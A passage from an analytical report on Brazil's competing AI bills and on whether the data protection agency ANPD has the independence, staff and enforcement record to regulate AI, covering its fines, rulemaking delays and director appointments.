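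The government would also turn CRIA from a council for cooperation between regulators into an advisory committee of civil society and business, including people affected by AI. This would give outsiders the kind of voice that Data Privacy Brasil wanted in CECIA, but regulators would lose their own forum. The ministers' council would become the main place to settle questions between regulators, most of whom would have no seat there.

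It is unclear how the two bills would work together if Congress passed both, because they divide some of the same powers differently. The deputies would need to reconcile them first.

#### What this would mean for an independent regulator

The government's bill does not let the council cancel a fine or close an investigation. Ministries often set policy for sectors that independent agencies regulate, so guidelines from ministers would not by themselves end ANPD's independence.

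The greater risk comes from article 9, under which regulators decide when to relax or waive companies' obligations, but must follow the council's guidelines. If the council wanted to help Brazilian health start-ups, it could call for lighter duties on diagnostic software. Anvisa would still write the exemption, but it would be under pressure to put industrial policy ahead of its own view of the medical risk. The amount of pressure would depend on how specific the guidelines were, and the bill doesn't limit how specific they can be.

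Ministers would also have a conflict of interest over the government's own use of AI. Renan Gaya, an official at the management ministry, told the September hearing that 42 public bodies were already using AI, with 117 systems in operation, according to Carneiro and Fernandes. ANPD would monitor the transparency of high-risk systems in the federal administration, but ministries that might be using those systems would sit on the council above it. The Senate text lets ANPD demand information from public bodies about any AI system they use, but the government's version limits this to high-risk systems.

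This is the government's clearest disagreement with Zanatta and Rielli, who wanted ANPD to lead the SIA and keep the power to intervene. Their 2024 article and Data Privacy Brasil's September amendments both predate the government's bill, so neither is a reply to it. The amendments would strengthen ANPD against other regulators but were not designed to protect it from a council of ministers.

CGI.br approved its assessment of the two bills on 23 January 2026. It noted that ANPD would have similar duties under both, but that the CBIA would be the highest authority under the government's plan. It welcomed the arrangements in both bills as diverse and collaborative, and raised no objection to the council. In most of the note, CGI.br argues that it should have a seat on CRIA, citing its research, training and public events on AI. It did not examine how ministers' guidelines might affect ANPD's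 independence, so its welcome is weak evidence that the council would be harmless.

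## Whether ANPD has the capacity and independence to enforce the law

In December 2024, Zanatta and Rielli warned that the wording of the bill could cause the SIA to lose its ability to regulate and supervise. They did not discuss whether ANPD had the staff, money or independence from government to use its powers, although their case depends on this because it relies on existing regulators.

In its collective submission of September 2025, Data Privacy Brasil's research team complained that X, LinkedIn, Meta and other companies had started training AI on their users' personal data by default. The team called ANPD's action "insufficient" against several companies doing this at once. The companies rely on "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using personal data. ANPD's own guide to this ground describes the right to object as essential. Brazil's data protection law already lets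 people object to some uses of their data, but the team thinks this right rarely works in practice.

In July 2024, ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or face a fine of R$50,000 a day. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. ANPD resolved the case quickly, but the outcome applied only to Meta.

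The team's solution is to put a right to object to AI training in the new law. ANPD would probably still have to enforce that right against most of these companies. In the same submission, the team proposes giving ANPD stronger powers over other regulators and requiring them to notify it of their regulatory sandboxes for AI, so that it could comment. This makes sense if ANPD has mainly lacked legal powers, but the extra work could make things worse if it has mainly lacked people and time.

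### From the Presidency to a regulatory agency

ANPD began with little independence. Congress had approved an authority with its own finances and no hierarchical superior, but the president vetoed that part of the law and created a weaker body by provisional measure in December 2018. Barbosa, in *Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, criticised the measure on behalf of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 30 civil society organisations. The president could appoint the directors without a Senate hearing, and his chief of staff could open proceedings to suspend them. The measure also ruled out new spending, which made it hard to hire specialists. Barbosa mainly objected that ANPD had to monitor how the government used data while answering to it.

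Later laws dealt with much of this criticism. ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), its first annual report as a regulatory agency, describes the main steps:

| Legal status | Directors | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Body within the Presidency, operating from November 2020 | Four-year terms as a rule | The Presidency supplied the budget and administration; ANPD had 36 appointed posts and borrowed all its staff |
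| Special autarchy, a legally separate public body, from 2022 | No change | ANPD ran its own administration, but still relied on support from the Presidency and, from 2023, the Justice Ministry |
| Regulatory agency, from September 2025 | Five-year terms | The law created 200 permanent specialist posts and more appointed ones |

The president now chooses the five directors, but parliament must approve them. ANPD could decide cases without anyone else's approval even in its first years, so the later changes mattered most for its administration. An authority that depends on a ministry for computers and contracts is still open to pressure, even if no minister can overrule its decisions.

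Law 15.352 of February 2026 made ANPD's change to a regulatory agency permanent. ANPD remains linked to the Justice Ministry, which is normal for a Brazilian agency and does not give the minister a say in its cases.

### More staff, but also more work

ANPD grew from 50 people in 2021 to 412 by October 2026, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores*, who took the figures from ANPD's review of its first six years. In slides presented to the Chamber, ANPD reported a workforce of 218 in September 2025, including interns and outsourced workers.

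Of these 412 people, 188 were on loan from other public bodies and 171 had temporary contracts, which can last up to five years, so few have a long-term future at ANPD. ANPD had not yet filled any of its 200 specialist posts. It plans to hold its first competitive exam in 2027, with 50 immediate vacancies (Gullino, 2026, *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas*). ANPD could therefore spend the first years of an AI law training people who will soon leave. Staff turnover was 27.6% in 2025, within ANPD's own limit of 35%.

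ANPD may also struggle to compete for technical staff. In November 2026 it opened the job of running its security incidents unit to people from outside the civil service. The job pays R$14,420 a month, about half the private-sector benchmark for a comparable manager, according to Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*. AI specialists would probably be at least as hard to attract.

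Money has been only one of ANPD's constraints. The agency reports that its budget has increased, but in 2025 it completed only 35% of its planned purchases, or 48% by value, against a target of 80%. Some of the rest were close to completion. A larger budget won't help ANPD much until it has more people to manage contracts, because it can't spend the money it already has.

Most of the new capacity was also meant for other work. The children's online safety law of September 2025 (ECA Digital) gave platforms duties on age checks, parental supervision, video games and advertising. A decree made ANPD responsible for writing the detailed rules and inspecting the platforms. This work overlaps with AI regulation, since recommendation systems and age checks often use AI, but it has little to do with hiring software or medical diagnosis.

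ANPD has started to prepare for AI too. It has launched a pilot sandbox on AI and data protection, and is setting up an internal AI centre to train specialists and build the infrastructure to analyse AI systems. Lucas Anjos, who heads its technology department, said AI was already a major concern for its inspectors and rule-writers, regardless of what happened to the bills in Congress (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). It is too early to know how much the centre will be able to do.

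### Slow rules and slow cases

Writing rules would be one of ANPD's main jobs under the SIA, but rulemaking is the weakest part of the agency's record. ANPD planned to publish two items from its regulatory agenda in 2025 but published neither. Queiroz found that by October 2026 it had finished or closed only two of the 19 projects on its agenda for 2025 and 2026. The unfinished projects included rules on AI, biometric data and the sharing of personal data between public bodies.

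At that pace, Data Privacy Brasil's proposal to make sectoral regulators wait for ANPD's parameters could delay those regulators' AI rules by years. ANPD's new staff may speed up its work, but most of them arrived only in 2026, so its record doesn't yet show by how much.

ANPD's early penalties were small, but they show that it was willing to sanction a federal ministry. In a review of two years of enforcement, the law firm TozziniFreire counted eight sanctions, including a single fine of R$14,400. The other sanctions went to public bodies. ANPD warned the Ministry of Health, for example, for failing to appoint a data protection officer and for not providing an impact report that ANPD had requested.

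The TikTok case was much larger. On 25 August 2026 ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for five violations of the data protection law. TikTok had used children's and teenagers' data without a valid legal ground, whether or not they had accounts, and had failed to take effective steps to prevent this. ANPD ordered ByteDance to delete the data, and the company agreed to a compliance plan. Accounts of users under 16 will have the strictest privacy settings by default, and people who watch without an account will see no advertising.

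ByteDance could appeal to ANPD's directors. In November the inspectors were still checking whether it had complied with the decision, and ANPD's six-year review did not make clear whether the company had paid the fine, according to Queiroz. Even so, the case is the best evidence that ANPD can act against a large technology company. The compliance plan may matter more than the fine, because it changes how the product works.

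The case was also slow. ANPD issued the fine more than a year and a half after setting out its evidence in a 2024 technical note. ANPD reports that its sanction cases took an average of 474 days from the formal charge to the first decision in 2023, and 609 days in 2024. It concluded none in 2025. The 2024 average covers only six cases, all left over from earlier years, so it partly reflects clearing a backlog. But if a case about the clothing chain's CV-screening software took as long as the 2024 average, the chain could keep rejecting applicants unfairly for about 20 months after being charged, unless ANPD ordered it to stop sooner.

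Queiroz emphasises that ANPD had concluded only eight of its 36 sanction cases by October 2026, leaving 78% pending. This makes its record look worse than it is. In the law firm article *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, Palhares (2026) counted 24 cases begun in the first seven months of 2026. If that is right, most of the pending cases were less than a year old. The official figures are also hard to reconcile, because ANPD's annual report implies nine first decisions in 2023 and 2024 alone, more than the eight concluded cases in the later review.

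The number of cases is not a good measure of ANPD's ability to regulate AI either. Twenty-one of the 36 cases came from a single exercise in which ANPD checked whether 56 organisations had a data protection officer and a way for people to contact them. ANPD charged the 21 that did not respond. Another 27 fully corrected the problem without a penalty, which supports ANPD's policy of trying guidance first. But checking whether a company has a contact person is much easier than finding out whether its software discriminates against women.

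Some pending cases are closer to the work the SIA would require. ANPD is investigating the phone company Claro over signs that it shared too much customer data with Serasa, a credit bureau. Another case concerns a health organisation that exposed the information of about 500,000 patients. Both sectors have their own regulators, so the cases could indicate how well ANPD works with Anatel and the health authorities.

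### Is ANPD too powerful already?

Data Privacy Brasil thinks ANPD does too little, but other critics think it has gained too much power over what people can do online. The dispute grew in August 2026, when ANPD suspended live streaming on the chat platform Discord. Moraes (2026) reported in *ANPD tem poder para fiscalizar Discord, mas competências ainda são discutíveis* that experts agreed ANPD could inspect Discord but thought the suspension was open to legal challenge.

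ANPD then prepared to check whether WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and ChatGPT were following Brazil's 2014 internet law. In *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*, Panho (2026) called ANPD the new "sheriff" of social networks. Days later, after the TikTok fine, *Anabolizada no governo Lula, agência abre nova era de controle das redes* (Panho, 2026) linked ANPD's growing strength to President Lula's government.

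ANPD's president, Waldemar Ortunho, replied in September that the accusations of censorship came from people who opposed inspection, and he described ANPD as "a body of the state" (Motta, 2026, *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes*). His history partly supports him. He is a retired army colonel whom Jair Bolsonaro, Lula's rival and predecessor, appointed in 2020, so he is an unlikely agent of Lula's government. But his reply does not answer the legal doubts about the Discord order, because an agency that is independent of the government can still exceed its powers.

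The AI bill would add less to ANPD's power over speech than these critics might fear. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the Senate committee added an article that allows only a specific law to regulate online content in ways that may affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. The committee also removed risks to freedom of expression and the integrity of information from the criteria for identifying new high-risk uses. So ANPD could not simply use the AI law to decide which posts a platform should promote. But it would keep its existing powers under the children's law and the internet law, so the dispute is likely to continue whether or not the bill passes.

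In September, technology companies also had the opposite worry, that a new Justice Ministry initiative would weaken ANPD's role in regulating large platforms (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*). They may not like ANPD's decisions, but a single agency is easier to deal with than several parts of government competing to write the rules.

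### Who will choose the next directors?

Ortunho's six-year term ended in November 2026. It was longer than usual because the first directors' terms were staggered so that they would not all end together. Iagê Miola, already a director, became interim president and was still signing orders in that role on 27 November.

An interim president can run the agency, but may hesitate to start large projects or to anger a government that could give him the permanent job. The board may also be down to three of its five directors. ANPD's annual report lists no successor to Arthur Sabbat, whose term ended in November 2025, and Ortunho's seat may be vacant too. The directors hear appeals against fines, so vacancies could delay the most important cases.

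The next appointments are the larger risk to ANPD's independence. Lula won re-election in October and will be able to nominate people for every seat on the federal regulatory agencies, according to VEJA's *Reeleito, Lula poderá indicar nomes para todas as cadeiras de agências reguladoras* (2026). That should include ANPD, now that it is one of them. Staggered terms are meant to stop one president from choosing a whole board, but they work less well when a president serves twice in a row. The government wants to act before a new Senate with a right-wing majority takes office. This would fill the vacancies sooner but could mean less scrutiny of the nominees.

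The rules on who can run ANPD may also loosen. The Senate was due to vote on 2 December on a bill to end the three-year wait before ministers, members of parliament, party leaders and campaign workers can run regulatory agencies, according to PB Agora's *Senado vota projeto que facilita a indicação de políticos para o comando* (2026). Without the wait, a president could move a minister straight to ANPD, where they might have to investigate the government's own use of AI. The ministers' council in the government's AI bill would put further pressure on ANPD.

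### Paid studies and Data Privacy Brasil

ANPD also hired five outside consultants, at R$82,847 each or about R$414,000 in total, for studies on subjects including AI, digital advertising and the protection of children. It funds the studies through a project with the United Nations Development Programme, to which it has transferred R$5.4 million. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*, questioned why ANPD required a doctorate but accepted one in any field.

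Paying for outside studies is not unusual for an agency that is still recruiting, and the cost is small compared with the work ahead. But if ANPD kept relying on consultants for its main subjects, it would lose much of that expertise when they left.

The choice of consultants matters more here because one of them is Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil. ANPD selected him in August 2026 through a public call with an eligibility check, a review of CVs and an interview. Queiroz found no evidence that ANPD had written the requirements to favour anyone.

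The organisation's training work for ANPD was also paid. A March 2024 contract with the organisation's teaching company, which Bioni legally represented, was worth R$300,000. The organisation defended the contract as lawful and said that Bioni's term on the National Data Protection Council had already ended. Queiroz dates that term from August 2021 to August 2023.

The 2026 consultancy cannot have influenced the September 2025 amendments, which came almost a year earlier. But the training contract came before the amendments, so Data Privacy Brasil had already earned money from ANPD when it asked the Chamber to give ANPD more power. In the same submission, it publicly called ANPD's work insufficient, which one would not expect from an organisation trying to please a client.
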